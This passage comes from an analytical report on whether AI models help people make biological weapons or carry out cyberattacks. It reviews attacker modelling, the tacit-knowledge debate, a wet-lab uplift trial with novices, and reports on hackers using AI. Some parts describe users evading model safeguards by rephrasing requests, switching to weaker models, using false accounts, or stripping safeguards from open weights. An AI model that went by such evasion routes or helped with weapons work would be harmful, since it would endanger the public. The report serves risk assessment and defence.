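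| Well-funded group | Recruits specialists | Millions of dollars a year or more | Poor organisation, secrecy, and no experience of the particular job |
| State | Permanent staff from many fields | Its own laboratories, and years to use them | Mainly fear of retaliation, although state programmes fail technically too |

### Attackers who watch and adapt

A grade describes what attackers have, but analysts must also judge how attackers will use it, and American experts argued publicly over this in 2008. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step from the decision to attack through to the number of victims. Experts assigned a probability to each branch, including terrorists' choices of target and weapon, and a computer multiplied the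 probabilities along each path.

At the department's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the model. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), advised against using the model. The committee criticised its mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, but its deepest objection was that the model treated terrorists' choices as random, as one might treat earthquakes. Terrorists look for weak targets and change their plans in response to defences, so the probability of each choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

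An invented example shows what difference this makes. Terrorists can take route A or route B, each with a 10% chance of success, and experts expect them to take A nine times in ten. The government then blocks route A completely. In the event tree, the chance of a successful attack falls by nine tenths:

before: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.10

after: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01

But terrorists who notice the block will all take route B, and their chance of success is still 10%.

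Five of the committee's members argued the point further in Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Every branch has a small probability, and multiplying many small probabilities gives a result close to zero. They argue that if analysts had used the method before September 2001, they would have put a small probability on the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and another on the choice of airliners as weapons, and would have dismissed the plot as insignificant. The mistake is to treat the attackers' own decisions as obstacles that they might fail to overcome. One of the committee's alternative models kept technical steps, which can fail, as matters of chance but treated the attackers' actions as decisions. In another, the defender spends money where the attacker can see it, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts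 with whatever it has bought.

In comments on a draft of the report, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. It said that the analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered how terrorists think, and that a committee member had agreed at a meeting that they might have. DHS admitted only one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results. It also said that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75 to 80% of the ranking.

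DHS's best argument was that the committee's alternatives assume an attacker who picks whatever does the most harm, which requires the attacker to know what that is. DHS wrote that even the US government, after a decade of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict the consequences of an attack, and that a realistic model should use the consequences the terrorists expect.

Both sides have a point, but they were describing different attackers. Fixed probabilities suit an attacker who carries on as before. The committee assumes an attacker who has excellent knowledge and isn't attached to any one method. In the example, terrorists who have never heard of route B, or lack the skill for it, won't switch to it, so the real risk is somewhere between 1% and 10%. An AI model that could compare the options for its user would presumably make real attackers more like the committee's, even if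 it taught them no practical skills.

The committee also told DHS to delete the part of the model that dealt with repeated attacks. It argued that a first attack would change everybody's behaviour so much that the old estimates would no longer apply. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ therefore suits repeated login attempts much better than repeated terrorist attacks. It may still be roughly right for failures that nobody else notices, such as an experiment that fails in private.

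### Why nobody can run the test

Nobody may lawfully build a biological weapon to find out how hard it is, whereas evaluators can settle an argument about a smartcard by attacking the card. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this prohibition and secrecy as reasons why AI's real effect on such weapons remains unclear. Those who hold the key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face keep it confidential to prevent misuse.

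Biosecurity analysts also have few real attacks to learn from, so they can seldom check expert opinion against them, as RAND's researchers could for hacking. The National Academies note that exercises in which analysts imagine an attack in detail have the same problem, and that analysts can invent plots without limit, so nobody can say when the list is complete.

Secrecy made even the official estimates hard to use. DHS initially classified its 2006 assessment as secret, and it expressed the results as relative risks without the constant needed to convert them to absolute ones. The National Research Council objected that nobody could then understand or reproduce the results, and that decision makers need some idea of how big a risk is. The 2018 committee used relative scales for its own reasons, but its readers similarly can't tell whether "medium" means one chance in ten or one in ten million.

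Biosecurity analysts mostly argue from history, from analogy with other crafts, and from experiments on harmless stand-ins, whereas another laboratory can find a mistake in a smartcard score by repeating the attack. Much of the case that AI will make little difference comes from history.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and people usually learn by practice. If making a weapon requires a lot of it, and an AI model can supply only words, then the model doesn't reduce the main obstacle.

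In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, uses the records of past weapons programmes to challenge the claim that new technology lets untrained people make biological weapons. She notes that people have made this claim about one new technology after another since the 1980s. In her main example, a Soviet institute in Russia designed two weapons and sent detailed instructions and samples to factories elsewhere. The factories' staff were professionals working for the state, with no need to hide from the police, but they could not produce either weapon until the designers came to help in person. Production at one site took five years. Even with a team from the institute working beside the local staff, adapting the instructions to the site took three additional years of experiments, and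 the resulting weapon differed from the original.

She describes tacit knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals may not realise that they do something in a particular way or that it matters, so others learn it only by working next to them for a long time. Teams build up knowledge that no single member has, and mostly lose it when they split up. Organisations have working habits that help or hinder learning. No one person can have all of this. Most secret programmes start with little relevant expertise, and the way they organise to avoid detection slows their learning further.

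Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a chatbot's instructions aren't enough for a novice, who can't tell which are wrong and would need to adapt even the correct ones to local conditions. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to check its answers in the lab. She also criticises assessments that stop at the design of a biological agent, because a weapon needs several later stages of work, each requiring its own skills, and trouble at any of them can ruin the project.

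How much comfort to take from a long chain of stages depends on the number of tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has seven stages and the attacker has an even chance of getting through each one. The chance of getting through all seven at the first attempt is

(1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1%. If the attacker can try each stage up to five times, it becomes

(1 − (1/2)⁵)⁷ ≈ 0.80.

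The chain is the same length in both cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly reply that the tries are not independent. Somebody who doesn't understand why a step failed may repeat the mistake five times. A secret programme may also lose its work between tries. She points out that the threat of an inspection or a police visit has led programmes to stop, move their equipment and perhaps destroy part of their stocks. So the chain is a strong barrier against attackers who can't diagnose their failures or can't keep trying after them, and a much weaker one against anybody else.

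In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera makes a similar argument from daily laboratory life. Olvera writes that biologists learn by apprenticeship, more like plumbers and surgeons than like other scientists. Instructions for even the most ordinary tasks leave out what an experienced person judges by eye or touch, and the material is fragile and easily contaminated. Someone working alone in a garage would often see experiments fail and might not find out why for weeks, if ever.

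The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult of the 1990s. According to Olvera, it had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Sørensen cites a reconstruction that counts at least six attempted biological attacks by the cult between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed. Olvera attributes the failure to mistakes that people with experience of that particular work would have caught. Sørensen adds that Islamic State spent more than $10 million a year on chemical and biological weapons but never produced a usable biological one. These cases are decent evidence that money and general scientific training are not enough, but weaker evidence about what a competent group would achieve, because they cover very few groups.

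A reader who had worked with DNA made that objection in a comment on Olvera's essay. The reader thought the cult was a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not happen again, that most of the material is sturdier than Olvera suggests, and that chemistry students learn in their first year to spot some of the errors described in the essay. The reader's counterexample was a 1984 attack in which members of a religious commune in Oregon made hundreds of people ill. The attackers' aims were far more modest than the cult's.

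Olvera doesn't think the barrier will last forever. Companies already run automated laboratories with some of the experts' judgement built in, although an expert has to calibrate them for every new kind of work. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually make expertise easy to transfer.

Peppin and colleagues, who include staff of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, reviewed the published research, whereas Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rely on experience and history. They concluded that the research did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Getting information is an early step in the process from intending harm to releasing a weapon, and they knew of no experiment that connected better information with success at the later steps. They still considered specialist training, well-equipped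 laboratories and materials "formidable barriers". They recommended studying the whole process, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does.

Peppin and colleagues mainly found that good evidence was missing. They call the existing studies nascent and often speculative, which is a reason to doubt both the alarming and the reassuring results. The chatbots in those studies, such as GPT-4, are also several generations old, so the part of the conclusion about what AI can explain is badly out of date, though the part about laboratories and materials is probably much less so.

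### How long does it take to learn?

Critics of the argument accept that tacit knowledge exists, but they doubt that an attacker needs all of it or that it takes as long to acquire as people suppose.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who, working alone, carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. From this case and earlier efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, they identify "elements of success" for technical projects, which they think a language model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

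The Norwegian case is evidence against Olvera's view of apprenticeship, since a determined person evidently learned difficult practical work without a master. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and where most of the difficulties Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes arise. It also has the same weakness as the story of the Japanese cult. Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. Their conversations with the models tested whether the advice was accurate, but a novice might be unable to use even accurate advice.

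Jia, Bostock and Mak probably make the more useful criticism in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, their own and their colleagues'. Earlier writers sorted tacit knowledge by why it is hard to pass on. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but often haven't, somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill such as muscle memory, and communal tacit knowledge is in how a group works together. Jia and colleagues think a threat is better judged by how long each skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous result requires it.

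| Skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out written instructions in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have known remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting the instructions to other equipment, scales or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

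They agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that expert judgement is a barrier for novices. Her example of a Soviet factory fits their table quite well, since the three additional years were spent adapting instructions to a new site, a skill they estimate takes months to years. But they reject treating all these skills as one category, because grouping basic technique with expert diagnosis makes all of them seem to take years to learn.

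Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are common. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. Amateurs have built laboratories at home. Training material is easy to find, and many standard procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

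These figures are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. Most of those students had teachers, working equipment, legal supplies and somebody to ask when something went wrong. An attacker working in secret would have few of these advantages. The estimate of "weeks without" supervision covers the manual techniques, which are the easiest part. An AI model might serve as the person to ask, if its answers are right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models had often given wrong advice in a 2025 trial with novices, so better models might prevent some of the failures that have been blamed on a lack of tacit knowledge.

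A more serious problem is that the whole argument depends on Jia and colleagues' premise that the simplest path to misuse "only requires foundational lab skills". If that is true, an attacker doesn't need the skills that take years to learn, and lack of experience is a poor defence. But if the simplest path also involves problems that nobody has documented, the number of biology graduates is irrelevant. Outsiders can hardly check the premise, because proving it in public would require describing the path.

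### The attacker each side pictures

The two sides disagree more about who is working in the laboratories than about the laboratories themselves. Some entries below are inferences from each author's examples.

| | Patience | Teaching | Tries | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Years, with interruptions | Little relevant expertise at the start, and nobody at hand who has done it before | Several, each costly to a secret programme | A complete weapon that survives every stage up to delivery |
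| Olvera | Unclear; may face weeks of unexplained failure | No mentor | Many, without learning much from them | A living pathogen, perhaps a deadlier one |
| Peppin and colleagues | Unclear | A chatbot and the internet | Unclear | A successful release |
| Brent and McKelvey | High | Self-taught, with a model's guidance | Repeated practice alone | Producing a dangerous pathogen |
| Jia and colleagues | Weeks to months | Public training material, with or without a supervisor | Enough to allow for error | The simplest harmful result |

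The analysts differ most in the goals they assume an attacker has. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly considers programmes that wanted something like a military weapon, and she has good evidence that these are slow and difficult. Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who would settle for much less. The National Academies had already warned in 2018 that attackers with smaller aims might not need every stage that Cold War programmes went through. A small group could be unable to build what the Soviet Union built and still be able to do serious harm, but it is easy to mistake the first claim for a denial of the second.

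How long an attacker is willing to keep trying matters nearly as much. SecureBio estimates that an attacker who gives up after two weeks will hardly get beyond basic technique. As the 2018 committee noted, one who is willing to spend four years could enrol at a university and learn with a supervisor, so the lack of a mentor would no longer be an obstacle. Claims about "novices" usually don't specify how long the person is willing to spend learning.

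Nearly all of this concerns people who start without training, while the Danish centre expects AI to help trained people most. The need for tacit knowledge does not stop someone who already has it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would say that even an expert has only part of what is needed to make a weapon, and the history of the Soviet factories supports her view for large programmes. The historical record is much less reassuring about experts with narrower aims, and the main protection may be that few of them want to do harm.

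The remaining dispute is whether a patient, self-taught person with a modest goal would keep running into failures that take years of experience to diagnose, and whether an AI model could diagnose them instead. Historical cases can't settle this, because nobody in the Soviet factories or the Japanese cult had such a model to ask. Researchers can at least test the question by giving harmless laboratory tasks to volunteers with no laboratory experience.

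## What have trials of AI help for novices shown, and which attacker do they represent?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet or other tools alone. To measure it, they set two groups the same task, give only one group an AI model, and compare the results. A difference near zero is the best experimental support available for the claim that AI adds little to the danger from biological weapons. But a result near zero doesn't show whether the task is feasible, because uplift is zero if everyone fails and also if everyone succeeds with or without AI.

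### Plans on paper

The first controlled studies, in early 2024, asked people to write plans. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people, including experts, students and novices, plan a large biological attack, some with a language model and some without. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Many people concluded that chatbots added little to a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the early evidence for substantial uplift as limited.

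RAND's participants used public models, which sometimes refused to help, so an attacker with an unrestricted model might have done better. OpenAI avoided this problem by using a research version of its model with fewer restrictions. Neither study could show whether participants could carry out what they had written. In 2025 a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory put novices in a laboratory, but only ten, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

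### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in a real laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use only the internet. The 77 in the other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

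Every participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, teach themselves to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. For the last of these, the trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Two other tasks tested whether people could handle small volumes of liquid accurately and measure RNA.

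The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to AI more than doubling them.

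Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Across all participants, none of the differences between groups in the core tasks or in measuring RNA was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group had a significantly higher success rate at growing cells (80% vs. 63%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

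The more surprising result may be that 55% of those with only the internet managed to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because beginners usually learn it from a mentor. The result supports SecureBio's view that people can pick up basic techniques quickly. The low success rates for assembling DNA and producing the virus seem instead to support those who stress tacit knowledge, although that depends on why people failed.

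Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. They chose the pooled model after the fact, which is a reason to trust it less, but it uses far more of the data and is probably the better guide to the size of the effect. For the AI models and novices in this trial, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

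The trial also had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Experts had expected AI to help much more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' predictions, 30% and 40%, were furthest from the actual results.

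Three months later, 65 of these people answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimates. A small change seems right, since the trial tested only one kind of person doing part of the work.

### How much of the failure was bad advice?

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of how the AI group approached DNA assembly. Before any lab work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a collection and a method for joining them. This step needs only a computer, so the models should have been good at it.

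The original analysis suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to assemble the DNA correctly.

Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

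The true figure for bench skill is probably lower. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also classified people by their last attempt, so someone who started with the right pieces, spoiled the bench work and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having planned badly.

Even so, the reanalysis substantially changes what the trial implies. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and then done as well as the 29, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded at this task, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. Overall success would have risen less, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus. With flawless DNA assembly and no other change, at most about 18% could have completed all three core tasks, which is still well above the 5% who did.

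Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that the 2025 models coped much worse with badly written questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. Before the reanalysis, the forecasters had predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. That figure may well prove too low.

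SecureBio's researchers would be expected to favour this answer, given SecureBio's view of tacit knowledge. But they took their counts from notebooks participants wrote at the time, which left limited room for wishful thinking. The main remaining uncertainty is how the other 31 people would have done at the bench with a correct plan, which only a new trial can settle.

### Computer tasks and elicitation

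*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Novices answered questions and worked on problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

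The multiple sounds more impressive than the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. (Those averages give a ratio of 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes some statistical adjustment.) At 17%, novices still got most answers wrong. The study had only 57 participants. Ten of them, none with a scientific background, did all the written and multiple-choice sets, and the other 47 typically did one programming task each.

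The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them, which may be the more important finding. The novices asked the wrong questions, or got good answers and failed to use them. Most of them were not very good at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. An uplift trial measures what a model and its user achieve together. If the user is the weak part, the same model could become more dangerous with a more skilled user or better software around it, without any new training.

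There were signs of this in the laboratory too. METR (2026), which tests AI models and employs one of the senior researchers on the Active Site trial, notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Some participants hardly used AI despite four hours of training in it, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

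Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models heavily, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide some of the benefit of using AI. Written advice may also be of little help with this kind of work. Zhang and colleagues could measure what users failed to get from a model by having it do the computer tasks alone, but a model can't do the laboratory work alone, so the laboratory trial has no comparable measure.

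Good elicitation is also easy to share, because one skilled person can work out how to get reliable help from a model and build the method into a program that everyone else uses. Smartcard laboratories similarly distinguish between finding an attack and repeating it from a script. METR warns that outsiders may need months to develop such elicitation programs for a new model, and a trial that starts soon after the model's release will miss those developed later.

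### Volunteers and attackers

The volunteers in the Active Site trial differed from a possible attacker in many ways, some of which make the trial understate the threat and others overstate it.

| | Volunteers | A possible attacker | The trial is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus for finishing | May care about little else, or may soon lose interest | Too reassuring about the most committed |
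| Hours | 156, with no study between sessions | Months or years | Too reassuring |
| Teamwork | None, and no messages to outsiders | Can divide the work and ask for help | Too reassuring about groups |
| Prior training | At most two weeks in a laboratory, though half came from biological subjects | Anything from none to a doctorate | Too reassuring about trained people, and somewhat too alarming about complete beginners |
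| Repeated attempts | Unlimited, free and safe | Each costs money and may lead to discovery | Too alarming |
| Laboratory and materials | Ready and legal | Must obtain them without attracting attention | Too alarming |
| Work required | Separate and partly simplified tasks | Every stage, in order, through to an attack | Too alarming |
| Model date | Mid-2025 | The best model available at the time | Too reassuring |
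| Safeguards | Filters off | Filters on, unless the attacker evades them | Too alarming about users of public chatbots |

These differences don't cancel out, because they apply to different people. The trial mostly overstates the risk from an untrained person working alone at home with an ordinary chatbot account, since few such people have a fully equipped laboratory and the public chatbot may refuse to help. It mostly understates the risk from a patient group with scientific training and access to a laboratory.

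Time may be the most important difference. The 156 hours come to about four working weeks. By SecureBio's estimates, that is enough to learn basic techniques but not to learn how to adapt instructions to new conditions. An attacker working forty hours a week for two years would have more than twenty times as long. The trial does not show whether the other 94% of participants would have succeeded with more time or had reached their limit.

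Teamwork matters because different people tend to succeed at different tasks. Suppose that three members of the AI group had worked together, each trying everything, and that the team needed only one success at each core task. Participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus, so the two harder tasks decide the result. If the members' chances are independent, the team's chance is roughly

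[1 − (1 − 0.16)³] × [1 − (1 − 0.18)³] ≈ 0.41 × 0.45 ≈ 0.18,

compared with 0.05 for one person. Real teams are less tidy than this, since their members may share the same misunderstanding or the same bad advice from a model. But a result for isolated individuals clearly shouldn't be quoted as a result for small groups.

The best performers also matter more to a defender than the average does. Nine of the 153 volunteers completed all three core tasks, five of them without AI. Uplift is a comparison between the groups with and without AI, so it isn't a measure of how well individuals did, but anyone who claims that novices cannot do this kind of work has to account for these nine. They showed that a few people with almost no experience could, in two months, teach themselves three of the skills needed to make a dangerous virus. They did not make one, and the trial left out much of what that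 would require, including setting up the laboratory.

It is uncertain how much protection the missing safeguards would have given. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Companies have since added stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company's public model switches to a less capable one after some questions about biology. Other defences are less consistent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models refused over 90%.

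Refusal rates for single requests overstate the protection against a persistent attacker, who can rephrase a question or try another company's model. Anyone with the right skills can also remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The trial's unfiltered models therefore offered roughly the help that a careful attacker could get, but more than a careless one would.

### Newer models and trained users

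By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. According to METR, this is partly because such trials are slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker computer tests are still reliable. Active Site plans to repeat its trial.

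The developers' assessments have become much less reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" for biological and chemical risk. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but was somewhat uncertain about this.

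This evidence differs in kind from the Active Site result, which it seems to contradict, and concerns models about a year newer. Anthropic relies on computer tests and on exercises in which people write plans, and companies also have reason to be cautious when deciding on safeguards. Tests on paper can overstate how much AI helps in the laboratory, as they seem to have done in 2025. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, gets somewhat closer to laboratory work by asking AI agents to interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks, but the agents do not perform the experiments. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's September assessment, urged the company to run more tests with people.

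In April 2026, Anthropic reported two such tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with PhD-level biologists. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, plans for a virology task contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The average was 6.6 in an earlier test with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Since the older model did better than its successor, small differences between models on this measure probably mean little. In the other test, which covered a whole catastrophic scenario, the assessors did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

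Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", who are very different from student volunteers. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Yet the only large laboratory trial tested novices. METR says trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

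The suspicious users Anthropic has described publicly were also trained people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which its models might have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic linked such efforts to "state actors of concern" but did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) adds that the users were scientists and that some had used false accounts or intermediaries to get access.

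Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, cautions that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme, and that the scientists may only have wanted the best tools for ordinary work. Some of them had far more training and time than the trial's volunteers. When Claude refused one group's request, the group took it to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

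## What do claims that AI cannot carry out serious cyberattacks assume?

Researchers can test claims about cyberattacks much more directly than claims about biological weapons, because they can lawfully attack their own computers, as Cloudflare did, and because real hackers leave traces that investigators can study. People who argue that AI adds little to the danger therefore rely either on what AI companies have seen hackers do with their models or on experiments in which models attack a test system.

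### Faster, but nothing new

In early 2024, AI companies began to publish accounts of how hackers use their models. That February OpenAI, working with Microsoft, wrote that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited, incremental help beyond what ordinary tools offered. Google took much the same view of Gemini in January 2025. Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* reported that government hackers from at least 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly for research, fixing code and writing content, and that Google saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported "no evidence of new tactics" among the hackers whose accounts the company had closed.

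Each company was mainly describing its own customers. OpenAI wrote that it could not verify what the hackers did elsewhere, and some of them were also looking into other companies' models. OpenAI thought one group, whose targets fit the interests of Chinese intelligence, worked like a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor". An agency running its own copy of an open model would not appear in these accounts, so the accounts are evidence about attackers who used a public chatbot and got caught.

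AI that gives attackers "nothing new" can still make them much more dangerous. OpenAI asked whether its models had given hackers anything they could not have found in public sources. By that standard, a group that finishes ten days' work in one day has gained nothing, but it can make ten times as many attempts, which greatly raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

Google had warned that its finding might not last, and it revised the finding within ten months. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) wrote that attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy malicious software that uses AI while it runs. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had code to exploit a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Google believes they developed the code with AI, which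 would be the first such case it has identified. It inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score.

The exploit worked only for someone who already had a user's login details, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them. Another case in the same Google document may matter more. A North Korean group sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance", although each request was for fairly ordinary work.

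### Forescout's two tests

Between February and April 2025, researchers at the security company Forescout collected more than 50 AI models to test, including commercial chatbots, open models that anyone can download, and "underground" models that sellers advertise to criminals. They gave the models two small tasks that involved finding a flaw in a short piece of code and two that involved writing a working exploit. On the flaw-finding tasks, 48% and 55% of models failed, and on the exploit tasks, 66% and 93% failed. IT Security Guru's *Forescout Vedere Labs shows “vibe hacking” isn’t quite the threat* (2025) summed up the result as "not yet an imminent danger".

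Forescout was unusually clear about the attacker it imagined, an opportunist with some knowledge of the subject who would not spend long tuning the model. The researchers used an ordinary chat window, ran each model's commands themselves, corrected its mistakes and gave it up to five tries at a task. They warned that better technique might get more out of the models, and thought the hours of work some exploits needed would deter less persistent attackers.

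The 93% failure rate is weaker evidence about the danger than it seems. It corresponds to 41 of the 44 models that Forescout managed to test properly, and most of those 41 had failed the easier exploit, which normally ended their test. An attacker could choose one of the three commercial models that solved the harder task, two of which were free to use. Those three succeeded on their second, third and fourth runs, so the failure rate would have been 100% if Forescout had allowed only one run each.

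A year later Forescout repeated the four tasks with eight newer models. This time the models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands, read the results and try again without a person stepping in. All eight found both flaws, four wrote the easier exploit, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5, also wrote the harder one. OpenAI's model refused both exploit tasks. Forescout recorded this as failure, but the refusals don't measure whether the model could have written the exploits.

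Forescout changed the models and the tools at the same time, so the improvement could come from either. However, Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder exploit, which its predecessor had solved in 2025 with a researcher correcting small errors. A skilled operator with the 2026 models might therefore have done better than the agents did alone.

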